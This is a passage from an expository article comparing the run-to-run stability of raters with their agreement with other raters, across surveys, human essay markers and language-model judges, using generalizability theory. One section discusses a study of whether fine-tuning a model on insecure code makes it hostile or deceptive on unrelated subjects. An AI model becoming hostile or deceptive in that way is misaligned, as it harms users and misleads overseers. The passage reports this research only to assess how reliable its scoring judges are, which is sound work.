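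Two other studies asked people the same questions twice and correlated their answers. *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* (Henry, Thielmann and colleagues, 2022) used a personality questionnaire of 100 statements. *Test-retest reliability of single-item assessments of immune fitness* (Verster, Mulder and colleagues, 2023) used single questions about mood, health and quality of life.

| Study | Sample | Time between answers | Reliability of single questions |
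|---|---|---|---|
| Hout and Hastings | US panels, 293 questions | Two years | Above 0.85 for 21%, 0.70 to 0.85 for 24% |
| Antoun and Cernat | Panels in seven countries, 14 questions | One year (two in the US) | About 0.94 for facts, 0.77 for self-assessments |
| Henry and colleagues | 416 people, 100 statements | 13 days | Median 0.65, range 0.39 to 0.84 |
| Verster and colleagues | 108 people | Very short | 0.67 to 0.90 |

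More than half of Hout and Hastings's questions scored below 0.70 by their own counts, although they conclude that most did well. Fifteen scored below 0.40, and most of those concerned discrimination or racial stereotypes. Factual questions about demography and religion did better than opinion questions. Antoun and Cernat cite Alwin's 2007 analysis of the same survey, which found averages of about 0.85 for factual questions and 0.66 to 0.68 for the rest. Scoring an essay is more like answering the second kind of question, since a marker cannot look up the right answer.

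People seem to answer vague questions less consistently. The least stable statement in the personality questionnaire, at 0.39, was about pretending to like someone to get favours. Henry and colleagues suggest that people imagine a different "someone" each time. A marker with a vague rubric may likewise interpret it differently each time. The most stable statement, at 0.84, was "I find it boring to discuss philosophy". But statements on which people differed widely also tended to be more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.74, so part of the gap between the two statements may come from the spread of the answers.

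The figures from Verster and colleagues may be too high, because people who answer again very soon can remember their first answers. *Single-Item Assessment of Quality of Life* appears to give more detail on the weakest of these results. The average score barely changed between the two occasions, from 7.52 to 7.41, but the differences between each person's two scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, compared with 1.0 for the scores themselves. The paper concludes that the two sets of answers agreed, partly because only 2.8% of the differences fell outside the limits of agreement. This is weak evidence, because the limits should contain about 95% of the differences however erratic the answers are. The limits were about −1.7 and 1.5 points, which is wide for scores that vary so little between people.

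### Why longer scales do better

Personality researchers rarely rely on a single statement. The HEXACO-100 groups its statements into facets of four, such as patience. Most of these facets are then grouped into six domains of 16 statements, such as agreeableness. In the 13-day retest, the median correlation was 0.65 for single statements, 0.81 for facets and 0.88 for domains.

An answer to one statement reflects the trait that all the statements in the group share, something specific to that statement, and the error of the occasion. Averaging n statements leaves the common part intact and divides the variance of the other two parts by n, provided that they are unrelated across statements:

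retest correlation = (common + specific/n) / (common + specific/n + error/n)

For a typical facet, a retest correlation of 0.65 for one statement leaves 0.35 for error. We can split the remaining 0.65 using Cronbach's alpha (not Krippendorff's alpha), which is based on how closely the answers to different statements correlate on one occasion. The median alpha for facets was 0.77, which implies a correlation of about 0.46 between two statements in the same facet. The common part is therefore about 0.46 and the specific part 0.19. With four statements, the formula gives 0.85, a little above the observed 0.81.

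The same calculation predicts 0.94 for domains, but the observed value is 0.88. The prediction may be too high because errors made on the same occasion are not fully independent. Someone in a bad mood may answer many statements more gloomily that day, and adding statements does not cancel an effect they share.

A model that gives each essay one overall score in a single run is more like a single question than a 16-statement scale. A rubric with many separate criteria is the equivalent of a long scale. Averaging scores across criteria can even out the peculiarities of each one, which repeating the same prompt cannot do.

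### Separating change from error

Retest correlations also fall when people really change. *Nuanced HEXACO* (Henry, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes a German sample of 882 people in which the median two-year retest correlation for single personality statements was 0.57. Two sets of answers are not enough to separate how much of the shortfall from 1 comes from change and how much from error.

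A third set can, under certain assumptions. Suppose that reliability is the same each time and that errors on different occasions are independent. Write s12 for the correlation between people's true parts at the first and second waves of a survey, and s23 for the second and third. The observed correlations are then

r12 = reliability × s12

r23 = reliability × s23

r13 = reliability × s12 × s23

Error weakens each correlation by the same factor, whatever the interval, but change accumulates from wave to wave. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third cancels the change:

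reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

If neighbouring waves correlate at 0.60 and the first and third at 0.50, reliability is 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.50, or 0.72. The correlation between true scores over one interval is 0.60/0.72, or 0.83. Someone with only two waves would have taken 0.60 as the reliability and attributed all the inconsistency to error.

The estimate is sensitive to the long-interval correlation, so the method needs large samples. If that correlation is 0.55 instead of 0.50, the estimate falls to 0.65, and if it is 0.45, the estimate rises to 0.80. Antoun and Cernat used a more general version, the quasi-simplex model, with five waves at a time and the same error variance in each wave.

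The third equation also assumes that once we know the second-wave answer, the first-wave answer doesn't help predict the third. This assumption fails when people change temporarily and then return to their usual state. For example, a worker might have a job in the first wave, lose it before the second and find another before the third. All three answers would be correct, but the model would treat much of the middle one as error. Hout and Hastings found low reliability for unemployment status and hours worked in panels that covered the 2007–2009 recession, and they attribute it to real changes in people's lives.

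A short retest, where available, offers a simpler check. *Nuanced HEXACO* divided the two-year figures by the 13-day reliabilities and got a median of 0.87 for the stability of what single statements measure. Most of the apparent inconsistency over two years was therefore error already present after two weeks.

### Self-ratings and ratings by others

Personality researchers often compare a person's answers to a questionnaire about themselves with the answers someone who knows them well gives about them. These two methods agree much less closely than a test and a retest do.

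| | Retest after 13 days | Agreement between self and other |
|---|---|---|
| Single statements | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Facets (4 statements) | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Domains (16 statements) | 0.88 | 0.54 |

All figures are medians. The retest column comes from Henry and colleagues. They took the agreement figures for facets and domains from an earlier study of about 2,860 students. The agreement figure for single statements comes from *Nuanced HEXACO*, which combined data on 5,978 people in Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. The gaps are approximate because the samples differ.

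If the shared fraction of variance is the same in self-ratings and ratings by others, it equals the correlation between them. A single self-rating would then consist of 30% shared variance, 35% method variance and 35% run error. More than half of the variance that recurs when people rate themselves again would therefore not be shared with ratings by their friends and relatives. Correcting for measurement error raises agreement on single statements only from 0.30 to 0.46.

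Longer scales reduce run error but leave much of the method variance, the repeatable part that others do not share. From single statements to domains, run error falls from 35% to 12% of the variance, while method variance stays at about 35%. The sincerity facet is an extreme case, with a retest correlation of 0.75 and agreement of only 0.20.

Other questionnaires give similar results. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* covers the 30 facets of the NEO, another widely used inventory, in four language groups. Average agreement ranged from 0.32 in the German sample to 0.47 in the Estonian one. In an earlier study that Henry and colleagues cite, the median retest correlation of NEO facets was 0.82.

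These gaps do not show that self-ratings are wrong. People know things about themselves that a friend cannot see, and friends notice habits that people overlook in themselves.

Stability still partly predicts agreement. Across the HEXACO facets, retest correlations and self–other agreement had a rank correlation of 0.69, so the facets that people rated most consistently tended to be the ones where others agreed with them most. Cronbach's alpha from the same retest sample did not predict agreement (rank correlation −0.07). Someone improving a questionnaire could therefore reasonably start by replacing its least stable questions. This may not work for the criteria in a model's rubric, because a model can be almost perfectly stable on all of them.

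### From respondents to texts

When people rate themselves in a survey, the variance behind the retest correlation comes from differences between people, whereas when one marker scores many essays, it comes from differences between essays. The two retest correlations are therefore not directly comparable.

If some survey respondents tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, the differences between respondents become more repeatable, which raises the retest correlation. The same habit in a single essay marker adds a constant bias, which does not affect the correlation. The range of quality in a set of essays is also unrelated to the range of opinion in a population. The retest correlation of 0.65 for a personality statement is therefore a poor target for an essay-scoring model, though it does show that human answers should not be expected to be exact.

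Agreement between people who rate texts varies widely with the task. In the studies already described, it ranged from 0.45 for medical interviews to 0.97 for short texts scored by nine people. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used a task that leaves a lot of room for judgment. Language models wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers, and trained raters scored 60 of them from 1 to 5.

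| Quality | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the interpretation | 0.545 | 0.782 |
| Preservation of nuance | 0.492 | 0.744 |
| Coherence | 0.492 | 0.744 |

So about half of the variance in a single rater's ratings was specific to that rater or that occasion. The second column follows from the first by the Spearman-Brown formula, so it is not separate evidence.

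The study's design also makes the coefficients a little uncertain. Han and colleagues used the consistency form of the ICC, which suits studies where the same raters score every text. Here, three of the four raters scored each text, in varying combinations. A text could get a higher average because it went to the more lenient raters, which this form of the ICC does not properly account for.

### Markers who scored the same essays twice

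Concern about human marking is much older than automated scoring. In their review of research on examination marking, Meadows and Billington trace it back to Starch and Elliott, who reported in 1912 that teachers gave widely different marks to the same English script. Comparing different teachers' marks is easier than comparing two readings by the same teacher, which requires going back to the same people. In *Estimating the Intra-Rater Reliability of Essay Raters*, Cohen (2017) notes that researchers usually infer a marker's consistency from correlations between markers. This method probably understates consistency because it counts a marker's stable preferences as error. Cohen instead proposes an estimate based on the correction for attenuation.

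Kayapınar (2014), in *Measuring Essay Assessment*, measured it directly. Ten experienced teachers scored 44 essays by university students of English in six sessions, with ten weeks between sessions and the essays in a new order each time. They gave an overall impression mark in the first two sessions, used a checklist in the next two, and used a detailed rating scale in the last two. The table summarises the ten correlations between each teacher's first and second scores:

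| Method | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Checklist | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Rating scale | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Explicit criteria seem to have helped, although the teachers were also more familiar with the essays by the time they used the criteria. Kayapınar describes the rating scale as slightly more consistent than the checklist, but judging by the medians, the checklist was more consistent.

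The differences between teachers are more striking than those between methods. One teacher's repeat scores were almost unrelated to the original scores under the first two methods, but the correlation was 0.76 when the teacher used the rating scale. Another teacher was least consistent with the rating scale, where the correlation was 0.02. A study with a single marker could have reached very different conclusions about human stability, depending on which teacher it used.

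Marks could change a lot even when the correlation was good. The teacher with the highest correlation for impression marks, 0.88, gave only three of the 44 essays the same mark twice and changed seven by more than 15 points out of 100. A student close to the pass mark could easily have passed in one session and failed in the other.

The teachers also differed in severity, which these correlations do not measure. In an analysis of nine of the teachers, Kayapınar attributes about two thirds of the total variance to severity. The analyses of variance for the separate sessions imply a smaller share, between 15% and 41%, so the exact share is uncertain. Even these smaller shares mean that a typical teacher's ratings were 6 to 9 points above or below the average teacher's.

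Nine of the twelve models in Sunkavalli's study reached a reliability of 0.80 on one run, higher than most of these teachers achieved with impression marks. But the models scored different essays on a different scale, used a rubric, and had no ten-week gap between runs.

### Annotators who labelled the same texts twice

*LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) offers a fairer comparison. A person and GPT-4o each assigned topics to the same news texts twice, with the same instructions and the earlier labels hidden. Krippendorff's alpha between the two rounds was about 0.80 for the person and 0.93 for GPT-4o. The model was more stable than this annotator, although one person may not be typical.

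People can be almost perfectly consistent when the task has firm rules and the material is familiar. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), the author labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents, which repeat many set phrases. Labels for matching phrases agreed more than 99% of the time across rounds weeks or months apart. The paper calls these figures an upper bound, because repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently, and notes that a second annotator might not have made the same choices.

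Interpretive labels are less repeatable. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the chain of causes. Months later, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The two sequences of labels were similar but offset by one step. A coefficient that compares labels segment by segment would count such a shift as disagreement on nearly every segment.

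*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) reports how three annotators scored 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Correlations between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.53 to 0.63. Four months later, two of the annotators scored 250 of the texts again. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores.

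This seems impossible, because stability of 0.58 for one annotator and 0.42 for the other should limit their agreement to √(0.58 × 0.42), or 0.49. The way Gailit and colleagues chose the texts probably explains it. They selected 220 of the 250 because one annotator's first score had been more than 50 points away from the average of the other two. Many of those first scores must have contained unusually large errors, which lower the correlation between the first and second rounds but are largely absent from the second round. The figures of 0.58 and 0.42 are therefore weak evidence of how stable the annotators were on ordinary texts.

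In interviews, one of the two annotators said that after several subjective texts in a row, they felt inclined to look for signs of objectivity in the next. An automated rater avoids this possible source of error if it scores each text in a fresh session. Both annotators recognised some of the texts after four months, but neither remembered the earlier scores.

### Collecting a matched benchmark

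To test whether a model is more stable than people, a researcher needs the model and the people to score the same texts with the same instructions and scale, then rescore a random sample of those texts under comparable conditions. The sample should be random because one chosen for disagreement distorts the result, as it did with the Estonian texts.

The format of a rating scale can affect reliability. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, studied 96 attitude questions from five three-wave surveys. Questions tended to be more reliable when they had more answer options and when more of those options were labelled in words, though differences in topic may explain part of this. Later work that Antoun and Cernat cite favours fewer options for attitude questions. Since nobody can say in advance which format will be more reliable, a model that scores from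 0 to 100 should not be compared with people who score from 1 to 5.

The number and kind of ratings in each average must match too. Suppose that one person's reading of an essay has 50 points of shared variance, 20 of personal preference and 30 of run error, and that preferences differ from person to person:

| Score | Correlation if the same people repeat it | Correlation if new people repeat it |
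|---|---|---|
| One reading by one person | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Average of three readings by one person | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Average of one reading each by three people | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The second row is the human equivalent of three runs of one model, because all three runs reflect the same preferences. Comparing the runs with a three-person panel favors the people on agreement, and comparing them with a single human reading favors the model on both tests.

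Published figures often mix these rows. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of texts in 28 languages that people labelled for emotion, distinguishes agreement between individual annotators from the reliability of their combined labels. Reliability tends to rise with each additional annotator, while agreement between individuals does not depend on how many there are. To estimate the reliability of the combined labels, the researchers randomly split the annotations into two halves, counted how often both halves put a text in the same category, and repeated this 1,000 times. Because each half has fewer annotations than the full set, the result probably understates the full set's reliability.

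Researchers sometimes compare each person with a panel average that includes that person's own scores, which inflates the human benchmark for agreement. In the example, one person's scores correlate at 0.61 with the average of three other people, but at 0.82 with the average of a three-person panel that includes them. A model that correlates at 0.70 with the panel would look worse than a typical member, even though it agrees with the panel better than a person outside it would. Researchers can avoid this by leaving each person out in turn and comparing both that person and the model with the average of the remaining people.

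The study needs several people, because Kayapınar's ten teachers differed so much, and enough texts to estimate each person's stability precisely. For a true retest correlation of 0.70, the standard error is about 0.08 with 44 texts and 0.04 with 200. A small trial can also overestimate reliability. In a pilot by Gailit and colleagues with 60 texts and two annotators, the correlation was 0.86, far above any correlation the three main annotators achieved on the full set.

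The best interval between readings is a compromise, because a wait of months makes markers less likely to remember their scores but gives their standards time to shift. Henry and colleagues consider two weeks reasonable for a questionnaire, but say the case for any exact interval is weak. Markers may remember a striking essay for longer than an answer on a five-point scale. A third reading helps to show whether standards have shifted. The essays have not changed, so if a marker's first and third scores correlate less closely than neighbouring ones, the likely cause is a gradual change in the marker's standards. The three-wave formula estimates reliability separately from that change.

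## Estimating both from one study

A rater's stability in one study is hard to compare with its agreement in another, because both coefficients depend on the texts being rated. With generalizability theory, a researcher can estimate both from a single set of scores. Cronbach introduced the theory in 1963 with N. Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser, sixteen years after arguing that different reliability coefficients rest on different definitions of error. The researcher estimates each source of variation separately and decides which ones count as error for a given purpose.

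### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every method scores every text, and each does so several times. Suppose three language models and a panel of teachers each score the same 100 essays twice, which gives 800 scores. The theory treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + text + method + text-by-method + run error

Each part after the overall average has its own variance, called a variance component.

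| Component | Where the variation comes from | Corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Some texts get higher scores than others, averaged over all methods | Shared variance |
| Text-by-method | A method repeatedly scores particular texts higher or lower than the other methods do | Method variance |
| Method | Some methods score higher than others across all texts | Bias |
| Run error | A method's scores for the same text change between runs | Run error |

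The method component, which describes how much the methods' biases differ, is easy to confuse with method variance, which is the text-by-method component. This model uses one set of components for all the methods, unlike the example of raters A and B, where each rater had its own variances.

### Recovering the components

Suppose the components are 50 for text, 30 for text-by-method, 10 for method and 10 for run error. Analysis of variance recovers them by comparing averages at different levels. Each average still contains some variation from the levels below, which has to come off:

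| Variance of | Value | Left over from other components | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two runs of one method on one text | 10 | 0 | Run error: 10 |
| The two-run averages, after removing each text's and each method's own average | 35 | 10/2 = 5 | Text-by-method: 30 |
| The 4 method averages | 10.35 | 35/100 = 0.35 | Method: 10 |
| The 100 text averages | 58.75 | 35/4 = 8.75 | Text: 50 |

Estimates from real data vary around these values. The estimate of a small component can be negative, and researchers usually set it to zero when that happens. Statistical software reports "mean squares", which are the same variances multiplied by the number of scores in each average.

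Without a second run, the first row of the table disappears, and text-by-method and run error merge into a single residual of 40. The researcher can still estimate agreement but not stability. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), on benchmarks scored by language models, makes this point about single-run designs. A study with many runs of a single model can estimate stability but not agreement. In the example, it would find a text component of 80 and could not divide it into 50 for text and 30 for text-by-method.

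### Fixed and random methods

The same components give different coefficients depending on whether the method could change. If a school will always use the same model, the method is "fixed". The model's peculiar reactions to particular essays will recur every time, so they count as real differences between essays:

stability = (50 + 30) / (50 + 30 + 10) = 0.89

If the model is only one of many methods the school might have used, the method is "random", and those reactions count as error:

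agreement in ranking = 50 / (50 + 30 + 10) = 0.56

This is the correlation to expect between single runs of two methods from the same pool. Bias does not affect it. When the scores themselves matter, as with a fixed pass mark, bias counts too:

agreement in absolute score = 50 / (50 + 30 + 10 + 10) = 0.50

Researchers call the ranking figure a generalizability coefficient and the absolute figure an index of dependability. They differ in the same way as the consistency and absolute-agreement forms of the ICC. The ranking figure assumes that one method scores all the essays. If a school sent some essays to one model and the rest to another, the models' biases would affect the ranking as well.

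Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, shows how much this choice can affect the result. In his invented example, two people mark each student's answers to three essay questions. The coefficient is 0.74 if the questions are a sample from many possible ones, and 0.88 if every future test will use the same three. The higher figure supports conclusions only about those three questions. Huebner, Skar and Huang (2025), in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, also found a gap in real data. Two trained raters scored 419 texts by Norwegian schoolchildren on eight scales, such as vocabulary and spelling. The index of dependability was 0.89 with the scales treated as random and 0.95 with them treated as fixed. Huebner, Skar and Huang warn against treating something as fixed just to get a higher figure.

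Researchers disagree about whether to treat language models as fixed or random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats them as fixed, because people choose a judge deliberately and seldom want conclusions about models in general. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) treats them as random when assessing how dependable scores are, because another researcher could reasonably have picked a different model. Treating them as random seems safer for scores that must stay comparable over the years, since companies withdraw and replace their models.

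Boustanifar and Mansouri's results also show why ranking and absolute scores need separate coefficients. They had seven models from different companies score 1,946 transcripts of companies' calls with financial analysts on 13 measures. On average, differences between transcripts accounted for 34% of the variance, constant differences between models for 33%, and the residual for 32%. For the average of all seven models, the typical coefficient was 0.84 for ranking and 0.72 for absolute scores. The gap was wider for some measures, such as how much uncertainty managers expressed (0.90 and 0.65), where the models mostly agreed on which calls contained more uncertainty but not on how much.

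### More runs or more methods

Once a study has estimated the components, a researcher can predict how well other designs would work before paying for them. Averaging over several methods divides the method and text-by-method components by the number of methods. Run error is divided by the total number of scorings. Suppose the school can afford four scorings per essay:

| Scorings per essay | Agreement in ranking | Agreement in absolute score |
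|---|---|---|
| Four runs of one method | 50 / (50 + 30 + 2.5) = 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Two runs each of two methods | 50 / (50 + 15 + 2.5) = 0.74 | 0.69 |
| One run each of four methods | 50 / (50 + 7.5 + 2.5) = 0.83 | 0.80 |

Each figure is the correlation, or its absolute equivalent, to expect if someone repeated the design with newly chosen methods. A single run of one method gives 0.56. Four runs of that method barely improve on this, and unlimited runs would reach only 0.63. One run each of two methods gives 0.71 with half as many scorings as the designs in the table.

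Under this model, more methods are never worse than more runs for the same number of scorings, provided the methods are about equally good. Adding a poor method to a good one can make the average worse.

The Spearman-Brown formula can overestimate how much repeated runs improve agreement. Applied to a single-run agreement of 0.56, it predicts 0.83 for four scorings, which is right if they come from four methods but much too high if they are four runs of one method. Brennan similarly warns that the formula treats all error as one quantity, although each kind of averaging reduces only some of it.

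Sunkavalli's essay scores show the same pattern with real variance components. The variances reported earlier, together with the 4,048 points from differences in the models' severity, give a stability of 0.91 for one run, an agreement in ranking of 0.72 and an agreement in absolute score of 0.60. Agreement in ranking would rise to 0.78 with four runs of one model and to 0.91 with one run each of four models.

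Messing found an even stronger case for more judges in AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots' replies are safe. Three judges rated 141 replies. Differences in the judges' overall strictness caused 43.8% of the uncertainty in the benchmark's average score, and their disagreements over particular replies caused another 16.7%. Variation between runs caused less than 0.5%. Moving from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Keeping three judges but using five prompts and eight runs would cut it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

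Adding texts cannot replace adding judges either. *Ask Which, Not How Good* considers benchmarks that compare AI systems by their average scores over many questions. If a judge favours one system's style, it does so on every question, so adding questions will not reduce this error.

### Human and model scoring of Chinese essays

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied the theory to writing tasks from the Advanced Placement (AP) Chinese exam. Thirty college students of Mandarin each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained human raters and seven language models scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. The models included ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT o1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each received the official rubric and sample answers.

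This design measures students rather than texts, so it has components for students, tasks and raters. A student-by-task component appears when some students do better on one task than on another. Song and colleagues analysed people and models separately. The table gives the components that affect the ranking of students, for the overall scores:

| | People, stories | Models, stories | People, emails | Models, emails |
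|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.286 | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.345 |
| Student-by-task | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.297 | 0.433 |
| Student-by-rater | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| Residual | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.088 | 0.396 |
| Coefficient, one rater, same task | 0.750 | 0.540 | 0.850 | 0.651 |
| Coefficient, one rater, new task | 0.566 | 0.392 | 0.535 | 0.289 |

The same-task coefficient is roughly the correlation between two raters' scores for the same texts. It treats the task as fixed, so student-by-task variance counts as true variance. The human raters agreed with each other much better than the models did, mainly because the models' residuals were more than four times as large. The new-task coefficient counts student-by-task variance as error, and it is much lower for both groups. A school that wants to know how well students write in general needs the new-task coefficient, but studies of essay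 scoring usually report something closer to the same-task coefficient.

For a test with two stories, two emails and two raters, the coefficient was 0.81 with human raters and 0.71 with models. The gap was wider for emails alone (0.72 and 0.51), and adding models would not have closed it. Based on the components in the table, even an unlimited number of models scoring two emails would reach only 0.61, compared with 0.67 for one person. The limit comes from the student-by-task component, which only more tasks can reduce.

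Song and colleagues also predicted the reliability of combined scores. Predicted reliability was higher for one person and two models than for three models, especially on emails. But on emails, it was higher still for one person and one model. They explain that the combined score was a simple average, so adding a second model cut the weight of the human score from a half to a third. Keeping the human score at half the weight would have avoided the drop in reliability. They conclude that schools should combine people and models rather than rely on models alone.

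The study supports that conclusion only in part. Its coefficients for models measure how consistently different models rank the students, not how well the models agree with people. The combined analysis treats "person" and "model" as fixed types of rater, so it counts any preference that all the models share as a real difference between students. The study had no repeated runs, so it cannot show how much of the models' large residuals is run error. It also used only thirty students and two human raters, and much stronger models have since replaced all seven models it tested.

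### Few methods, shared errors and unequal raters

A study with hundreds of texts can still estimate the method component badly, because the precision of that estimate depends on the number of methods. Suppose we estimate from three methods' averages that method biases have a variance of 10, or a standard deviation of about 3 points. If biases are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from 1.6 to 20 points. With twelve methods and the same estimate, it runs from 2.2 to 5.4 points. Adding texts would hardly narrow either interval. The estimate of the text-by-method component is limited in a similar way, because many texts can show precisely how much three particular models disagree but not whether other models would disagree as much.

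Errors that all the methods share are a more serious problem, because analysis of variance counts them in the text component, which raises the agreement coefficient. In Sunkavalli's data, the average of all twelve models over three runs would have a ranking coefficient of about 0.98. But if the models' scores were equally variable, that average would correlate with the human scores at only about 0.58. The ranking coefficient does not measure this shortfall, some of which is probably due to noise in the human scores.

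Including people among the methods helps, but one coefficient for the whole group can still hide weaker agreement between models and people. With three models and a panel, three of the six pairs consist of two models. An average agreement of 0.56 could therefore combine 0.70 between models with 0.42 between each model and the panel. A researcher who wants to know how well models match people should report the correlations between each model and the panel separately.

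The basic analysis also assumes that all methods have the same amount of run error and method variance. Pooling raters A and B, whose run errors were 5 and 35, would give 20, which describes neither rater. In an extreme case, Boustanifar and Mansouri found that two of their seven models gave more than 99% of the transcripts a political-risk score of exactly zero, and left those two out of the analysis of that measure. Calculating each method's stability separately and repeating the analysis without each method in turn can reveal less obvious differences. When Messing repeated the analysis without each of the three safety judges in turn, the judges' share of the uncertainty stayed between 68% and 83%, so no single judge was responsible for the result.

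Components can also go out of date. In September 2026, Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 of the transcripts with newer models from OpenAI and Google. The correlation between the two companies' models rose from 0.37 to 0.61 on a measure that required counting specific details, such as names and dates, but only from 0.91 to 0.92 on sentiment. A school that plans its scoring from an old study may therefore pay for more models than it needs for some qualities, and it cannot tell which qualities without a new crossed study.

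## What studies that measured both have found

The formulas show that a rater can pass one test and fail the other, but we need data to know how often this happens. Several recent studies report both stability and agreement for the same rater on the same texts. No fixed pass mark suits every set of texts, so it is more useful to compare automated raters with people who did the same task, and with each other to see whether the most stable rater also has the highest agreement.

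### Two small judges with opposite rankings

In Tiwari's study, which raters look more reliable depends on which of the two criteria is used. GPT-2, a very small, old language model, gave three answers to each of 100 questions on factual knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people and two small open models scored the 300 answers from 0 to 100.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
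|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human average | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Bias | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

LLaMA was more stable than Qwen but showed less agreement between methods. The difference in correlation is only weak evidence that Qwen agrees better, because the 95% confidence intervals (0.15 to 0.41 and 0.18 to 0.49) overlap heavily. The difference in average distance is far stronger evidence, though much of it probably comes from LLaMA's larger bias, which a user could estimate and subtract.

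LLaMA's lead over Qwen in stability is also less clear than it looks from the percentages. LLaMA changed its score for about 8 of the 300 answers and Qwen for about 23, but LLaMA's changes appear to have been larger. The standard deviation averaged 0.28 points for LLaMA and 0.40 for Qwen across all 300 answers. If one run differed from the other two whenever a score changed, the typical change was about 22 points for LLaMA and 11 for Qwen. Tiwari does not report the judges' temperature, so some of this stability may come from that setting.

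The nine annotators agreed unusually well, with an average correlation of 0.967. The absolute-agreement ICC for their average rating was 0.996, which implies about 0.965 for a single annotator. Because this is almost the same as the correlation, the annotators must have been almost equally severe.

One possible explanation is that GPT-2's answers were easy to score because most were plainly right or plainly wrong. Another is that the annotators followed a shared convention, such as giving almost nothing to any wrong answer, however well written. Tiwari does not describe how the annotators were recruited or trained. Noise in the human scores cannot explain the low correlations, but a convention the judges were never given could. If so, a different panel of annotators might have agreed better with the judges.

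The two judges correlated with each other at 0.531. If they had nothing in common except what each shared with the human panel, the expected correlation would be the product of their correlations with the panel, 0.275 × 0.340, or about 0.09. Most of what they shared was therefore absent from the human scores. A shared bias toward long answers does not explain this overlap, since controlling for length changed each judge's correlation with the human scores by less than 0.03.

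The results by subject suggest that the poor agreement is better explained by the judges' difficulty with the problems themselves. On factual questions the correlations with people were 0.59 for LLaMA and 0.68 for Qwen. On mathematics they were 0.03 and 0.51, and on reasoning and writing neither judge's correlation exceeded 0.16. A judge that cannot solve a problem will struggle to tell a right answer from a confident wrong one, and it may make the same mistake on every run. Stronger models should struggle less, and Jung and colleagues found that model size was a key factor in agreement with people. Tiwari's figures are therefore good evidence that the gap between stability and agreement can be very wide, but they don't reliably show how wide it is in larger models.

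### When a stable judge meets a second judge

The main experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested whether training a model to write insecure code also makes it hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the models' replies from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned with human values. Its stability was excellent, with an ICC of 0.977, but when GPT-4.1-mini scored 100 of the same replies, Krippendorff's alpha between the two judges was only 0.63 and their rank correlation was 0.60.

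The paper calls the first result near-perfect and the second moderate, and presents the comparison as validation of the scoring, but the comparison does not support that conclusion for individual scores. Claude's scores varied far too little between runs to explain the disagreement, so the two judges must differ in some repeatable way unless GPT-4.1-mini's scores were very erratic. The comparison included no human scores, so it cannot show which judge was closer to the scores people would give.

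The paper's main conclusions depend less on the judge's reliability because they rest on differences in average score between two versions of a model, one trained on insecure code and the other on secure code, with 720 replies from each. Subtracting one average from the other cancels any constant bias, and averaging nearly eliminates the judge's run-to-run error. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model tested, the difference was 3.1 points in one training run and 4.4 in another. A judge's quirks are unlikely to produce a gap that large, and a separate test of truthfulness showed a consistent pattern.

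A judge's bias could more easily account for smaller differences. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the gap was 0.3 points in one training run and 1.0 in the other, and only the second was statistically significant. A gap that small could arise if the training also changed the model's style and Claude gave that style lower scores. Rescoring replies from both versions with the second judge would show whether the gap depends on the choice of judge.

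### Consistency within and between models

*On the Consistency of Automatic Scoring with Large Language Models* (Xue, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared models from five companies that repeatedly scored students' answers from a science assessment and from a public collection of graded student writing. Each model's consistency with itself was almost perfect at every temperature. Consistency between models was moderate, and higher for questions that were easier to score.

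*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) gives further details of that study, whose five models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A majority vote over five runs of one model raised quadratic weighted kappa with the human scores by less than 1%. A vote across the five models helped more, but average kappa still reached at most 0.60. All five models would pass a stability test, but even their combined vote falls below the usual agreement threshold of 0.70.

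Xue and colleagues found no association between a model's consistency with itself and its accuracy, partly because the stability figures were all close to 1 and so varied too little to predict much. Consistency between models, however, had a strong positive relationship with accuracy, which supports using a second model to look for problems.

They also describe consistency within models as an upper bound on consistency between models. The ceiling formula is slightly looser, since it allows two models to agree with each other more than the less stable one agrees with itself.

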